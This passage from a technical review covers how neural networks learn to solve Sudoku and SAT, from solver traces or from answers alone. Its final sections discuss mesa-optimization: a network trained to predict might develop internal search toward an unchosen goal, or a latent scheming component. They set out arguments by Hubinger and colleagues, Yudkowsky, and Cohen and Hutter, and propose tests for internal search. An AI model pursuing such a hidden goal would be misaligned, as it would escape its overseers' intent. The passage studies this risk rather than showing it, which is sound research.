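| Masked diffusion, Kim and colleagues | 89.49% | 49.88% | 74.97% |
| Backtracking traces, Giannoulis and colleagues | 99.5% | about 98% | 98.9% |

The 98% in the last row can be calculated from the two figures beside it. The network in that row, unlike the other two, had trained on puzzles that require guessing.

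Over the whole collection, the solver-order network did better than its solver, which finishes 1.9 million of the 3 million puzzles (63%). The solver stops when its strategies run out, but the network always writes another digit, in effect guessing and then continuing as if the guess were right.

Luck could account for much of the 32.57%. A coin toss solves a puzzle half the time if it needs one choice between two digits, and a quarter of the time if it needs two such choices. The network also makes ordinary mistakes. If these alone would ruin 13% of the boards, as they do on the puzzles the solver can finish, its guesses must succeed 37% of the time to produce the observed score. If they would ruin half, as they do for puzzles rated 3 to 3.5, its guesses must succeed 65% of the time. A 37% success rate requires no skill at guessing, but 65% is better than a single coin toss.

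The network may also have picked up a technique that isn't among the seven, or worked out part of the solution internally. To check, one could run the solver until it gets stuck, give the network that board, and record its next digit. When the chosen cell has two candidates, a network that is guessing will be right about half the time. Accuracy of 90% would mean that it can narrow down the candidates in a way the solver can't.

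Kim and colleagues' masked diffusion model did better on these puzzles, although it can't backtrack either. They attribute the better result to its training, in which it had to fill in blanks from many more combinations of visible cells. With the same weights, the model solved 3.62% of these puzzles when the program chose the next cell at random, 9.44% when it chose the cell with the highest probability and 49.88% when it chose the one with the largest margin.

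### Hard cases that never reach the test

Other studies leave out difficult instances in less visible ways. Giannoulis and colleagues stop a search when it reaches a maximum length, and they acknowledge that their backtracking method works only for small instances. Phua and colleagues test only formulas that have a solution, so their networks never have to complete a search that finds no solution.

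Most of those formulas are also planted, meaning that the generator built them around a chosen solution. In these formulas, each literal agrees with that solution four times out of seven on average, rather than half the time, so the more often a variable appears without a minus sign, the more likely it is to be true. When Phua and colleagues trained and tested on ordinary random formulas with 50 variables at the harder ratio of 4.26, the standard network's score barely changed, from 16.5% to 16.0%. The score of the version that couldn't attend to earlier steps fell from 28.9% to 25.6%.

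*Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a test set that mixes planted satisfiable formulas with random unsatisfiable ones. This mixture makes the problem worse, because a network can improve its score a little by checking whether the signs are lopsided, without solving any formulas.

### Keeping the input short

Phua and colleagues tried to stop a network's reliability from depending on the length of its trace. In one experiment, they trained networks on only the first eight decisions of each trace and then let them run for longer. As the token limit rose, the standard transformer soon stopped improving, while the version that couldn't attend to earlier steps kept solving more formulas.

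They also inserted three decisions from unrelated problems between the formula and the current state, which should not change the next move. The standard transformer almost never chose the same variable as before. The version with earlier steps blocked made the same choice in all 1,800 trials when positions were renumbered from the same starting point at each decision, and nearly always did with ordinary positions.

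Renumbering positions did little to increase the number of problems solved. On graph colouring, where linked nodes must get different colours, the blocked version solved 69.5% of problems with renumbering and 72.5% without it. Rotary positions hadn't been enough for Pan and colleagues either. Phua and colleagues leave open whether other position schemes would help.

The token limit may matter more than they suggest. They blame unfamiliar positions for the blocked version's low score on 50-variable formulas when the history stays in its input. But 70.3% of those runs ended because they reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, which is nearly all the failures. On graph colouring with 30 nodes, raising the limit had a large effect:

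| Token limit | Earlier steps blocked | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| 4,096 | 90% | 68.5% |
| 8,192 | 97% | 68.5% |

With 50 nodes and the highest limit, the blocked version solved 96.2% and the standard one 0.2%.

Deleting the history also keeps the input for each decision at about 1,300 tokens, however long the search has been running. Deletion works only if the state is in a usable form. When the program wrote out the simplified formula instead of the value of each variable, the blocked version solved only 4.7%, although the simplified formula contains the same information in principle.

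A standard transformer with unmodified attention, trained on 100,000 single states that were each paired with the correct next action, solved 93.0%, close to the 93.4% of the blocked version without history. With 5,000 states, it solved 69.3%. Both approaches remove the growing trace from the input, but the formula still gets longer with more variables, so neither would fix a failure caused by the distance to the first clause.

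Another limit is the amount of computation a transformer can do before each token. Looped transformers raise it by sending their vectors through the same layers many times. DPLL traces probably don't run into this limit, since one pass through the layers is enough to check all the clauses.

### Larger formulas and larger grids

The scores below are for 3-SAT with the history left in the input and a program doing the unit propagation. The 30-variable scores come from a single training run.

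| Variables | Earlier steps blocked | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 93.5% | 62.5% |
| 50, random formulas | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| 75, random formulas | 11.4% | 6.4% |

The 75-variable networks were trained on formulas of that size, so their low scores aren't a failure to generalize. Some of the standard networks hardly learned at all. A program that used the same propagation and backtracking but guessed at random solved 57.5% of the 75-variable formulas, and programs using either of two simple rules for choosing variables solved all of them. These programs write no tokens, so the token limit doesn't affect them.

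A network that uses one token per placement has 729 such tokens for 9×9 Sudoku, but a 16×16 grid has 4,096 possible placements and a 25×25 grid has 15,625. Such a network, trained only on 9×9 puzzles, has no tokens for most of the moves on these larger grids. The boxes also change size, so a network would have to relearn which cells share a box. For example, the cell R4C4 is in the central box of a 9×9 grid but in the top-left box of a 16×16 grid.

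*Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* avoids this problem by training on larger puzzles directly. It fine-tunes a language model on traces from a short program, for three sizes of Sudoku that appear to be 9×9, 16×16 and 25×25. As the grids grew, the steps that coordinate the rest of the work made up a smaller share of the examples, and the model stopped learning to do them. To correct this, the researchers counted those examples 5 times for the smallest grid, 20 times for the middle one and 100 times for the largest.

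They also trained on 10,000 SAT formulas with 8 to 20 variables, including extra copies of the larger formulas, and tested on the same range. This is a reasonable way to build a model that has to work on 20 variables, but it can't show whether the model would work on 21. Testing that requires keeping the largest sizes out of the training data.

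## Networks trained on answers alone

A network can also learn Sudoku or SAT without seeing a solver's steps. A solution-supervised network trains on puzzles paired with their finished grids, or on formulas paired with one bit for whether each has a solution, and must learn its own way to get the answer. The accuracy of such networks is a baseline for judging how much training on a solver's steps helps.

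Networks that output the whole answer in one pass solve almost no hard puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports a score of 0.0% on Sudoku-Extreme for a network with 27 million weights trained to do this. The networks that succeed run the same layers many times before they answer.

### One computation, many rounds

In a looped network for Sudoku, each of the 81 cells has its own vector. In every round, each cell receives messages from other cells, and a small network uses them to update the cell's vector. All cells and rounds share the same weights, so running more rounds adds computation but no weights. After each round, an output layer turns every cell's vector into probabilities for the nine digits. The training loss averages the usual −log p penalty over the cells and rounds. If the penalty applied only after the last round, the learning signal would have to travel back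 through the whole run, and it tends to fade on the way.

If a 4 at R6C2 leaves a neighbouring cell with one candidate, the network can fill in the 4 in the first round and the neighbour's digit in the second, which would be constraint propagation. Because the network updates all the cells together, it could fill every cell that has one candidate in a single round, whereas a trace needs a token for each. It can also overwrite a wrong digit in a later round without any equivalent of `[pop]`. But the penalty depends only on the digits, so the network may learn some other method that gets them right.

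### The first looped networks

Palm, Paquet and Winther introduced Recurrent Relational Networks in 2018. Their Sudoku network passes messages only between cells that share a row, column or box, so each cell receives messages from 20 others. The network doesn't have to discover which cells constrain each other, but it still has to learn how they do. The training set had 180,000 puzzles with 17 to 34 clues.

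NeuroSAT, which Selsam and colleagues released the same year, applied the idea to SAT. Literals send messages to the clauses that contain them, and the clauses send messages back. After the last round, each literal votes, and the average vote determines whether the network answers satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The only training label for each formula was whether it was satisfiable. The training formulas had 10 to 40 variables and came in pairs that differed in a single literal, like the marginal pairs that Pan and colleagues used later.

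NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of formulas with 40 variables as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Sorting the literals' vectors into two clusters also gave a satisfying assignment for about 70% of the satisfiable ones. When run for more rounds than in training, the network solved some formulas with as many as 200 variables, but its success rate was lower. It typically predicted "unsatisfiable" until its vectors converged on a solution, so that prediction mostly indicated that it hadn't found one.

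The repeated computation can also be a transformer. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) trained a Recurrent Transformer, which sends the vectors of all the cells through the same attention layers many times. They also built the rules of Sudoku into its training.

Both Sudoku networks did very well on the puzzles Palm and colleagues collected, but those puzzles were fairly easy. Giannoulis and colleagues retrained both networks on puzzles from their own random generator, using the developers' code. The middle column below covers the 1.9 million Kaggle puzzles that Shah and colleagues' seven-strategy solver could finish.

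| Network | Training puzzles | Random puzzles | Puzzles the solver finished | Palm's puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Relational Network | Palm's | 79.3% | 90.7% | 98.9% |
| Recurrent Relational Network | Random | 92.4% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Recurrent Transformer | Palm's | 82.2% | 93.9% | 99.5% |
| Recurrent Transformer | Random | 92.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Trained on backtracking traces | Random | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

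Retraining on different puzzles narrowed the gap to the trace-trained network from nearly 20 points to about six. Without it, the comparison would have overstated the benefit of traces.

The remaining gap is almost entirely in the harder puzzles. The retrained Recurrent Transformer was 0.2 points behind the trace-trained network on puzzles the solver could finish. Its 92.5% on the full Kaggle set of 3 million puzzles implies about 81% on the 1.1 million the solver couldn't finish, and the same calculation gives about 82% for the Recurrent Relational Network. The trace-trained network scored about 98% on those 1.1 million. Traces that include guesses therefore help most on puzzles that require guessing.

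Training on traces without guesses gave much worse results on those puzzles than training on answers alone. Shah and colleagues' solver-order network solved only 33% of them. Some of that difference must come from the training puzzles, because that network had never trained on a puzzle of this kind. The networks also differ in size and in how much they compute per puzzle, so the six points are only a rough estimate of how much training on the steps helps.

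Looped networks can change any digit in a later round. This makes it misleading to apply to them Giannoulis and colleagues' argument that the older networks can't recover from an error because they predict the whole solution in a single forward pass. The better objection is that the penalty doesn't train looped networks to recognize an error.

### Learning from a thousand puzzles

Recent work has concentrated on Sudoku-Extreme, usually with its small training set. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* introduced that benchmark and describes HRM, a looped network with 27 million weights. HRM reads the grid as a plain list of 81 cells, without information about which cells share a row, column or box. It trained on 1,000 puzzles, each in about 1,000 shuffled versions made by, for example, swapping digits or exchanging rows within a band. These versions help the network learn which features of a grid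 don't matter.

HRM keeps two sets of vectors, one updated by a fast module and the other by a slow module. In each cycle, the fast module runs twice and then the slow module runs once. Each step runs this cycle twice, and then the network outputs a full grid and training applies the penalty. The next step continues from the same vectors. There are up to 16 steps of 24 layers each, for a maximum of 384 layers. To save memory, the learning signal passes through only the last two of the six module runs in each step. HRM solved 55.0% of the test puzzles.

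Its developers compared the fast and slow modules to processes in the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that one set of vectors simply holds the current answer and the other serves as scratch space. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) therefore uses a single two-layer network, run 21 times per step, and sends the learning signal through a full cycle of seven runs. With 5 million weights, it solved 87.4%. The table shows the effect of changing one feature at a time.

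| Version of TRM | Board accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for scratch space and answer | 82.4% |
| Four layers, with fewer repeats | 79.5% |
| Attention between cells instead of a fixed table of weights | 74.7% |
| One set of vectors instead of two | 71.9% |
| Learning signal through the last runs only, as in HRM | 56.5% |

The last row is the most informative, because the change it tests brings TRM almost back to HRM's score. HRM's shortcut is valid if the vectors have stopped changing by the end of each step, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they hadn't.

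The complete TRM has a separate learned weight for each pair of positions in the grid. The row on attention shows that this helps on a board that never changes size, but the same design scored 0.0% on mazes with 900 cells, where attention scored 85.3%.

Several later analyses confirm that the hierarchy matters little. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* compared HRM with a transformer that loops over a single set of vectors, and the simpler network solved slightly more Sudokus. The networks without a loop still had more than 30 cells wrong at the end. The ARC Prize Foundation tested HRM on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, each with its own rule. It found that repeated steps with a penalty at each one raised HRM's accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-speed design added only about three points.

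*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reviews similar work, including a method by Dillon that reached 97% on Sudoku-Extreme by running several networks and taking the answer of whichever stopped first. A network that stops early is apparently more likely to be right.

A network trained on one board size can fail on another. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) took an HRM trained on 9×9 grids and tested it on 4×4 grids, which are much easier for people. The HRM solved none of them and got 29% of the cells right, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of the four digits at random.

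### A network that eliminates candidates

The highest scores on Sudoku-Extreme come from a network paired with a program. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) give a small looped transformer, LDT, the board as 729 on/off values, one for each digit in each cell, which show whether that digit is still a candidate. LDT scores every candidate, and the program removes those that score below about 0.1. If some cells still have several candidates, the program picks one of these cells at random, fills in the digit that LDT rates highest, and runs LDT again.

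The network also outputs a warning that the board has become unsolvable. When the warning is strong enough, or a cell has no candidates left, the program abandons the attempt and restarts from the original puzzle. It runs many attempts in parallel until one of them fills the board. This resembles the restart method of Giannoulis and colleagues, but here an attempt may contain any number of guesses.

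LDT is trained without steps from a solver. During training, it works on boards produced by its own eliminations and guesses, and the targets come from the known solution. If the board still agrees with the solution, the network should keep the solution's digits and remove the rest. If a guess contradicts the solution, the network should give the warning. A quarter of the puzzles start with some wrong digits filled in on purpose.

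LDT can recognize dead ends before a contradiction appears, which the networks of Phua and colleagues couldn't do. This may be because LDT trains on states that it reaches itself, but the problems also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. LDT's training also penalizes removing a correct digit eight times as heavily as keeping a wrong one, because losing a correct digit, like a false backtrack, ruins the attempt.

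One LDT with 800,000 weights, trained on 1,000 puzzles, solved 99.988% of the 422,786 test puzzles within 1,000 rounds of search and 99.999% within 10,000. Over three training runs, it gave four wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts. In its other failures, it ran out of time without answering. The 100% score comes from 15 separately trained networks, and an answer was accepted only when three of them agreed. A short program that checks the rows, columns and boxes would also have caught the four wrong answers.

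Solving the puzzles depends heavily on search. After a single round, 75% were still unsolved. Longer training reduced the median search from 1,142 forward passes per puzzle to 162, so deduction learned in training can replace some of the guessing.

Davis and colleagues also tested LDT on unfamiliar puzzle sizes, using a Sudoku variant made of any number of six-cell hexagons. They compared it with a network of the same design that was trained to output the whole answer at once.

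| Hexagons in training | Hexagons in test | LDT correct | LDT wrong | Direct answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 9 and 10 | 99.4% | 0.2% | 78.4% |
| 4 to 6 | 7 to 10 | 77.2% | 15.8% | 32.6% |

When the training puzzles were close in size to the test puzzles, search made up for the network's weaker deductions. In the second row, LDT's eliminations were no longer reliable, and search can't recover a correct digit that the network has eliminated. All the sizes fitted into one fixed grid of 25 possible hexagons, so LDT faced larger puzzles but no unfamiliar positions.

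### A denoiser with a memory

*Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues, 2026) combines a looped transformer with diffusion. A diffusion model learns to recover clean data from data mixed with random noise. Here the clues stay fixed, the other cells contain noise, and the network predicts the finished grid. It also passes a memory vector for each cell to the next step, and no noise is added to these vectors.

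This network trained on the full set of 3.83 million puzzles, with shuffling. Attention runs only between cells that share a row, column or box, so the structure of the puzzle is built into the network. During training, the noise on the board shrinks from step to step until none is left. Training runs had at most 160 steps, but accuracy kept rising as the researchers extended test runs to 10,000 steps.

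The network solved 99.90% of the puzzles when every step replaced all the empty cells with fresh noise at full strength. When every step reused the same noise, accuracy fell to 37.57%. The type of noise hardly mattered as long as it was new each time. The noise seems to push the network out of wrong answers, but it normally has no effect once the network has found the right one. In 99% of test runs, the network settled on an answer and kept it for another 500 noisy steps.

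### Reading the scores side by side

These networks share a benchmark, but they start with very different help:

| Network | Training puzzles | Other help | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 1,000, shuffled | None | 55.0% |
| TRM | 1,000, shuffled | One weight per pair of cells | 87.4% |
| HRM with repeated runs | 1,000, shuffled and partly filled | Many runs per puzzle and a vote | 96.9% |
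| Looped denoiser | 3.83 million, shuffled | Attention follows the rules; up to 10,000 steps | 99.90% |
| LDT, one network | 1,000, altered by symmetry | Candidate grid and a search program | 99.999% |
| LDT, 15 networks | 1,000, altered by symmetry | The same, plus agreement between three | 100% |

Small differences between rows are weak evidence that one model is better than another, because results for the same model vary between papers. Davis and colleagues measured 79.5% for a public reproduction of TRM, eight points below the original figure, and *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* reports 63.5% for HRM, eight points above the original figure.

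Altering the training puzzles matters a great deal when there are only 1,000 of them. LDT trained on unaltered puzzles memorized them and solved 31.6% of the test set. When the program rotated and relabelled the board at each step of the test, the same network solved 96.5%, but 3.5% of its answers were wrong. Trained on the full set, LDT solved 99.994% without any altered copies.

The trace-trained networks aren't in the table because their published scores are for easier collections. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained theirs on 2.7 million Kaggle puzzles, in six passes, and reached 97.5% on puzzles of the same kind. They didn't try a thousand shuffled puzzles, so their result doesn't prove that traces need millions. General language models, which write out their reasoning in their own words, scored 0.0% on Sudoku-Extreme in 2025. Davis and colleagues found that leading models now solve 44% to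 68%.

### Propagation, search or repeated guessing

A looped network writes no steps, so researchers have to infer its method from its behaviour and its activations. In the smallest and clearest case, Palumbo and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer trained to label formulas as satisfiable or not, and narrowed part of it to 34 neurons. The formulas had two literals per clause and only five variables. The first layer collects the clauses, and the second tests the formula against different assignments in parallel. Five variables have only 32 assignments, so the network can try them all. Forty variables have about a trillion, which is more than any network has neurons. A fast general method exists for two-literal clauses, but nothing in training required the network to learn it at that size.

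On Sudoku, some looped networks seem to draw conclusions one after another. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) measured the length of the chain of deductions in each of Palm's puzzles by counting how many rounds of naked and hidden singles a simple solver needed. The network in that study improves its answer in repeated sweeps, and the number of sweeps it took had a correlation of 0.85 with the length of the chain. Puzzles with long chains are also harder in other ways, so this is good but not conclusive evidence of propagation. In an example from *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) that looks similar, a looped transformer got 31 cells right after its first step, then 53, 60 and 74, and then all 81.

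Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed HRM's error on single Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and found that it typically stayed flat for many steps and then fell to zero almost at once. The average error over all the puzzles declines smoothly only because these drops come at different times. In many failures, HRM's vectors settled on a wrong grid and stayed there. In the example that Ren and Liu examined most closely, the wrong grid broke few rules, and the grids between it and the solution broke slightly more.

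HRM could fail on a puzzle with one empty cell. On puzzles this simple, it found and kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. A solver that applied the rules of Sudoku would fill the cell and stop. HRM had trained only on hard puzzles, and its method didn't carry over to easy ones until Ren and Liu added partly filled grids to the training set. The method was tied to how full the training boards were, much as a procedure can be tied to the problem sizes in training.

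Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons, and they improved it by giving it more guesses. They relabelled the digits of each test puzzle in nine ways, ran HRM on each version, and took a vote among the runs that stopped by themselves. This raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Accuracy reached 96.9% when they also used the partly filled grids and ten copies of the network saved at different points in training.

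"Guessing" only partly describes HRM's behavior. If each run had an independent 55% chance of success, always picking the best of ten runs would solve more than 99.9% of puzzles. Relabelling the digits improved accuracy by much less. Either the vote often picked the wrong answer or, more likely, HRM fails on many of the same puzzles however their digits are labelled.

The sudden drop is also consistent with a solver that propagates constraints. One TRM step runs its small network 21 times, enough to follow a fairly long chain of forced moves. If a step settles on a backdoor, the singles that follow could fill the rest of the board before the network outputs its next grid. The output would then look the same as a lucky guess at the whole solution.

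*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* shows that many failed runs would have succeeded with more steps. On 1,000 very hard puzzles, the attention version of TRM solved 59.2% within the usual 16 steps and 87.5% within 512. The version with fixed weights went from 74.4% to 91.9%. The attention version's vectors kept changing strongly until it solved a puzzle. At the solving step, the vectors that hold the answer nearly always made their largest change so far, and then they settled. The puzzles it never solved were not rated harder than the others.

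The timing of the late solutions hints at the method. Half of them came within 46 steps after step 16. If a network had the same small chance of success at every step, regardless of what it had tried, a quarter would come within 19 extra steps and three quarters within 92. The observed figures are 17 and 114, which is close to what repeated tries would produce, with a longer tail because some puzzles are harder for the network than others. A systematic search that never repeated a possibility should finish most of its puzzles sooner, but nobody has tested for repeats directly.

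The looped denoiser has a memory that could hold a record of failed attempts. Drozdova and colleagues interfered with it halfway through runs of 400 steps, with the noise at full strength:

| Change at step 200 | Puzzles solved by step 400 |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| New noise in the visible cells | 96.8% |
| Memory set to zero | 91.2% |
| Memory moved to the wrong cells | 56.1% |
| All memory values shuffled | 2.4% |

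The memory clearly matters, since scrambling it makes the run fail. But erasing it lowers the score by only about five points, because the network can usually solve the puzzle again in the remaining 200 steps. The memory could hold a half-finished solution or a list of failed guesses, and either would explain these results equally well.

Direct searches for constraint checks have had mixed results. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* trained linear probes on HRM's activations to detect whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule. The probes were right about 88% of the time, but the paper doesn't give the score for a trivial guess alongside that figure. Removing the directions the probes found reduced HRM's accuracy no more than removing random ones. Replacing HRM's slow vectors with those from another puzzle had a much larger effect and even changed some of the printed clues to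 match that puzzle. The slow vectors therefore contain the solution in progress, but nobody has found the part that checks it. In Kniazev and Fijalkow's trace-trained network, by contrast, researchers have found row, column and box directions and the heads that use them.

The evidence suggests that networks trained on answers alone use propagation on puzzles that need little else, and make repeated attempts on the hardest ones. LDT does search, but an ordinary program makes its guesses and restarts.

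### When traces are worth their cost

Traces have the clearest advantage when a problem may have no solution, because a legal DPLL trace can prove this, while NeuroSAT outputs "unsatisfiable" without a proof. Traces are also better for finding where a run went wrong, or when the model must be an ordinary causal transformer without a loop, built-in grid or search program.

Training on answers is the better starting point for a fixed board with few examples, or when there is no solver to record. The puzzle's known symmetries then replace much of the extra data that training would otherwise need. LDT's training took about 13 minutes on one graphics processor. Training on answers also suits problems that need deep guessing, because a looped network's input stays the same size however many guesses fail.

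Looped networks don't necessarily run fewer layers in sequence than networks that write out traces. A 250-token trace from an eight-layer network takes 2,000 layers in sequence. TRM's 16 steps take 672, but the denoiser's 10,000 steps take 80,000. The comparisons so far vary the network, the data and the amount of computation along with the traces. A fair test would train one network design on the same puzzles with and without traces, allow both versions the same number of sequential layers, and score them on Sudoku-Extreme and on puzzles that need no guessing.

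## Deciding whether the network searches internally

A solver searches, so a network that predicts the solver's output might have to search too. Some AI safety researchers worry that, for the same reason, training a network only to predict could produce one that runs its own search towards a goal nobody chose. Solver traces offer a small test case because they record exactly what the solver tried and in what order.

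### The argument from prediction

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective, and if it explicitly represents that objective. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights for ones with a low penalty. If training finds a network that is itself an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer (an inner optimizer). They warn that its objective could agree with the training penalty on every training example but disagree with it elsewhere.

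The definition depends on how a system works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. A network that solves 99% of Sudokus may be searching, or it may be applying rules tuned during training.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people could require a process similar to human judgment, including reasons for preferring one decision to another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the factors, but a network that has to predict the factors after seeing the product must factorize it. The same is true of planted SAT formulas, because the generator starts from the assignment that the network has to find.

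Hubinger and colleagues also use a toy model to ask when search pays. Training can spend a total amount of optimization P on N kinds of instance, each of which needs its own method. Building a network that does an amount x of search on each instance costs f(x) out of that total. Each instance then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Search becomes more worthwhile as the variety of instances grows. Suppose P is 1,000 and building in search of strength 10 uses 500 of it. With 10 kinds of instance, tuning alone gives each kind 1,000/10 = 100, while adding search gives 500/10 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 kinds, tuning alone gives each kind 1, while adding search gives 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

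Sudoku fits the model only in part, because every puzzle shares the rules for singles, which the network can learn once in training and use on every board. But a guess that works on one board is little help in choosing a guess on the next.

### Objections to it

The comparison of difficulty shows what the training penalty rewards, but training may not produce it. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, critics object that one can infer little about what a limited network will learn from the best possible score on a task. Yudkowsky answers that he was only rebutting the claim that networks trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Another commenter points out that prediction doesn't always require simulation, although the more detail a prediction has to get right, the more it must resemble a simulation.

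Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons to doubt their concern that training may produce a network that searches. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training on it need not produce a searcher. Limits on computing time should favour rules worked out in advance over search at run time. Gradual training may never reach a searching network if having part of a search algorithm is no better than having none. They add that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

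Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer a short version of the argument that Yudkowsky posted on Twitter. It holds that if you can simulate a person reasoning about means and ends, "somewhere inside you is the ability to do math and means-end reasoning." Cohen and Hutter mostly dispute the conclusion drawn from this. They argue that imitating people requires only the rather lazy planning that people do. A planning routine also has to be given a goal and a list of available actions, and the plan it returns need not be carried out. A network could contain such a routine without being steered by it towards any end of the routine's own.

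The solver experiments can't settle that dispute, because they bear only on whether a network searches at all.

### Search in the tokens and search in one pass

When a network writes `D 1 D 2 4 [BT]`, it guesses, reaches a contradiction and backtracks, all in the text. The network and its text together carry out a search, but no single forward pass has to search. In the compiled DPLL network, for example, no pass computes where a guess would lead.

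Internal search would have to happen between reading one token and writing the next. For example, the network would compute what follows from placing a 6 in a cell and what follows from placing a 9, then write only the 6.

Full traces give a network little reason to search internally. Kniazev and Fijalkow's solver guesses in random order, so when a cell has two candidates, it tries the wrong one first half the time. The best prediction gives each digit a probability of one half, for a penalty of 0.69. A network that worked out the right digit internally and gave it a probability of 99% would get a penalty of 0.01 when the solver guessed right and 4.6 when it guessed wrong, an average of 2.3. Training therefore pushes the network's output away from any answer it might have found by looking ahead.

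An ability that doesn't improve the predictions is also likely to decay. Cohen and Hutter make this argument about a hypothetical scheming part of a network, and it applies equally well here. If a network learns to recognize both pictures and recordings, and later trains only on pictures, its weights shift to suit pictures and it gradually loses its ability to recognize recordings. Cohen and Hutter note that the details depend on the network's design.

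The less of the solver's work a trace shows, the more a single pass has to do:

| Training sequence | What one forward pass has to work out |
|---|---|
| Every guess and every failure | The next forced move, or whether a contradiction is already visible |
| Placements without the eliminations behind them | The eliminations that make the next placement possible |
| Only the decisions that survived | Which values would have led to dead ends |
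| One backdoor guess | Which digit lets simple rules finish the board |
| The answer alone | The whole solution |

Shah and colleagues' traces belong in the second row.

Qin and colleagues trained one network on full CountDown searches and another only on solutions, leaving out the failures. They then counted the wrong answers each network reached before finding a right one. The network trained on full searches made many mistakes on the same problems as the recorded search, so it had copied the search, including its weaknesses. The network trained only on solutions needed fewer than ten attempts on most of the problems it solved.

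Four numbers form six pairs, and any of four operations can combine each pair, so there are 24 possible first steps. There are then 12 possible second steps and 4 last steps, which makes 1,152 paths in all. After reinforcement learning, the solution-only network solved 82 of 200 new problems on its first attempt, so it must often choose a good first step before writing the steps that depend on it. The scores don't show whether it looks two steps ahead or has learned which numbers tend to combine well.

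### What would count as evidence

Four findings would together make a strong case for internal search. In Norvig's hard grid, where R8C7 can hold only 6 or 9, they would look like this:

1. The network represents the alternatives. Its activations show that both digits are open, including the one it won't write.
2. It computes their consequences. Before it writes anything, the activations show which placements would follow from the 9 and, separately, from the 6.
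3. Its choice depends on comparing them. If a researcher edits the activations so that the 6 appears to lead to a contradiction, the network switches to the 9.
4. Its performance holds on new sizes, or on longer chains of consequences than any in training.

The third finding comes closest to Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it tests whether the network rates its options by some standard. The fourth is the weakest evidence, because a network that searches can still fail on larger instances when the input is too long for its attention, and a good rule of thumb can work at many sizes without search.

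A researcher shouldn't expect a separate component that does the searching. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, argues against the idea of an "optimization module" separate from the rest of the network.

The XY-wing, an elimination that depends on three cells, shows why the second finding is necessary. A person may find it by trying both digits in one of the cells, which is a small search. A network could instead learn to recognize the pattern and make the elimination directly. Both methods make the same eliminations, so only the activations can show which one the network uses.

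### Applying the list to networks trained on traces

Kniazev and Fijalkow's network satisfies the first condition because it represents the alternatives, which are the candidates for every empty cell. But probes have only found information about the current board. Editing the network's representation of that board changed its next move, and the neurons that detect naked singles need only that representation. Nobody has checked whether the network also represents the board that would result from a guess it hasn't made.

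The training gives little reason to expect an internal search. Besides the random guesses, only 0.9% of the traces were longer than 250 tokens. A finished grid takes 81 tokens, so nearly every trace had fewer than 170 tokens of failed placements and bookkeeping, all written out.

Pan and colleagues' DPLL networks were also trained on complete searches, and their accuracy collapsed on formulas larger than those in training. This suggests that they didn't learn a general method, whether written out or internal. Nobody has probed these networks, so the first three conditions remain untested.

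Looking ahead would help Shah and colleagues' network more, because it has to reproduce the results of unwritten eliminations. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that its solver could not. Lucky guesses could explain much of that success, and learned patterns could explain how it reproduces the eliminations' results.

The restart network of Giannoulis and colleagues is the most promising candidate for internal search. It trains only on guesses that lead to a solution, called backdoors. A solver can confirm that a digit is a backdoor only by trying it and following the consequences to the end. The training target is thus the result of a search over every possible guess, but the trace omits that search.

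On more than 80% of the puzzles, the network needed fewer guesses than the oracle that fills a random cell correctly. The oracle has access to the solution, so the solution alone can't explain the network's advantage. The network must have some information about which correct digits unlock the rest of the board.

That information might come from working out a placement's consequences or from cues on the current board. A digit tends to unlock more if its row, column and box contain many cells with only two candidates, since removing one of the two leaves a naked single. A network can count such cells without simulating future placements.

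Two tests would help to separate these explanations. The first is to give a simple classifier the solution and a few counts of this kind, and see how close it comes to the network's median of 1.5 guesses. If it matches the network, look-ahead isn't needed to explain the result. The second is to sort the backdoors by how many rounds of singles it takes to finish the board after the guess. An eight-layer network that follows consequences one round per layer can follow only a few rounds, so its success should drop sharply at some number of rounds, whereas the success of a network that relies on cues should decline more gradually.

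Looped networks have more room to search internally, because they can compute hundreds of layers before they answer. The timing of their late solutions looked more like repeated tries than a systematic search.

### A network that searches a graph

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on a task designed to require look-ahead. The input is a list of one-way connections between points, with no loops, plus a start and a goal. The network must use a single forward pass to name the next point on a path to the goal.

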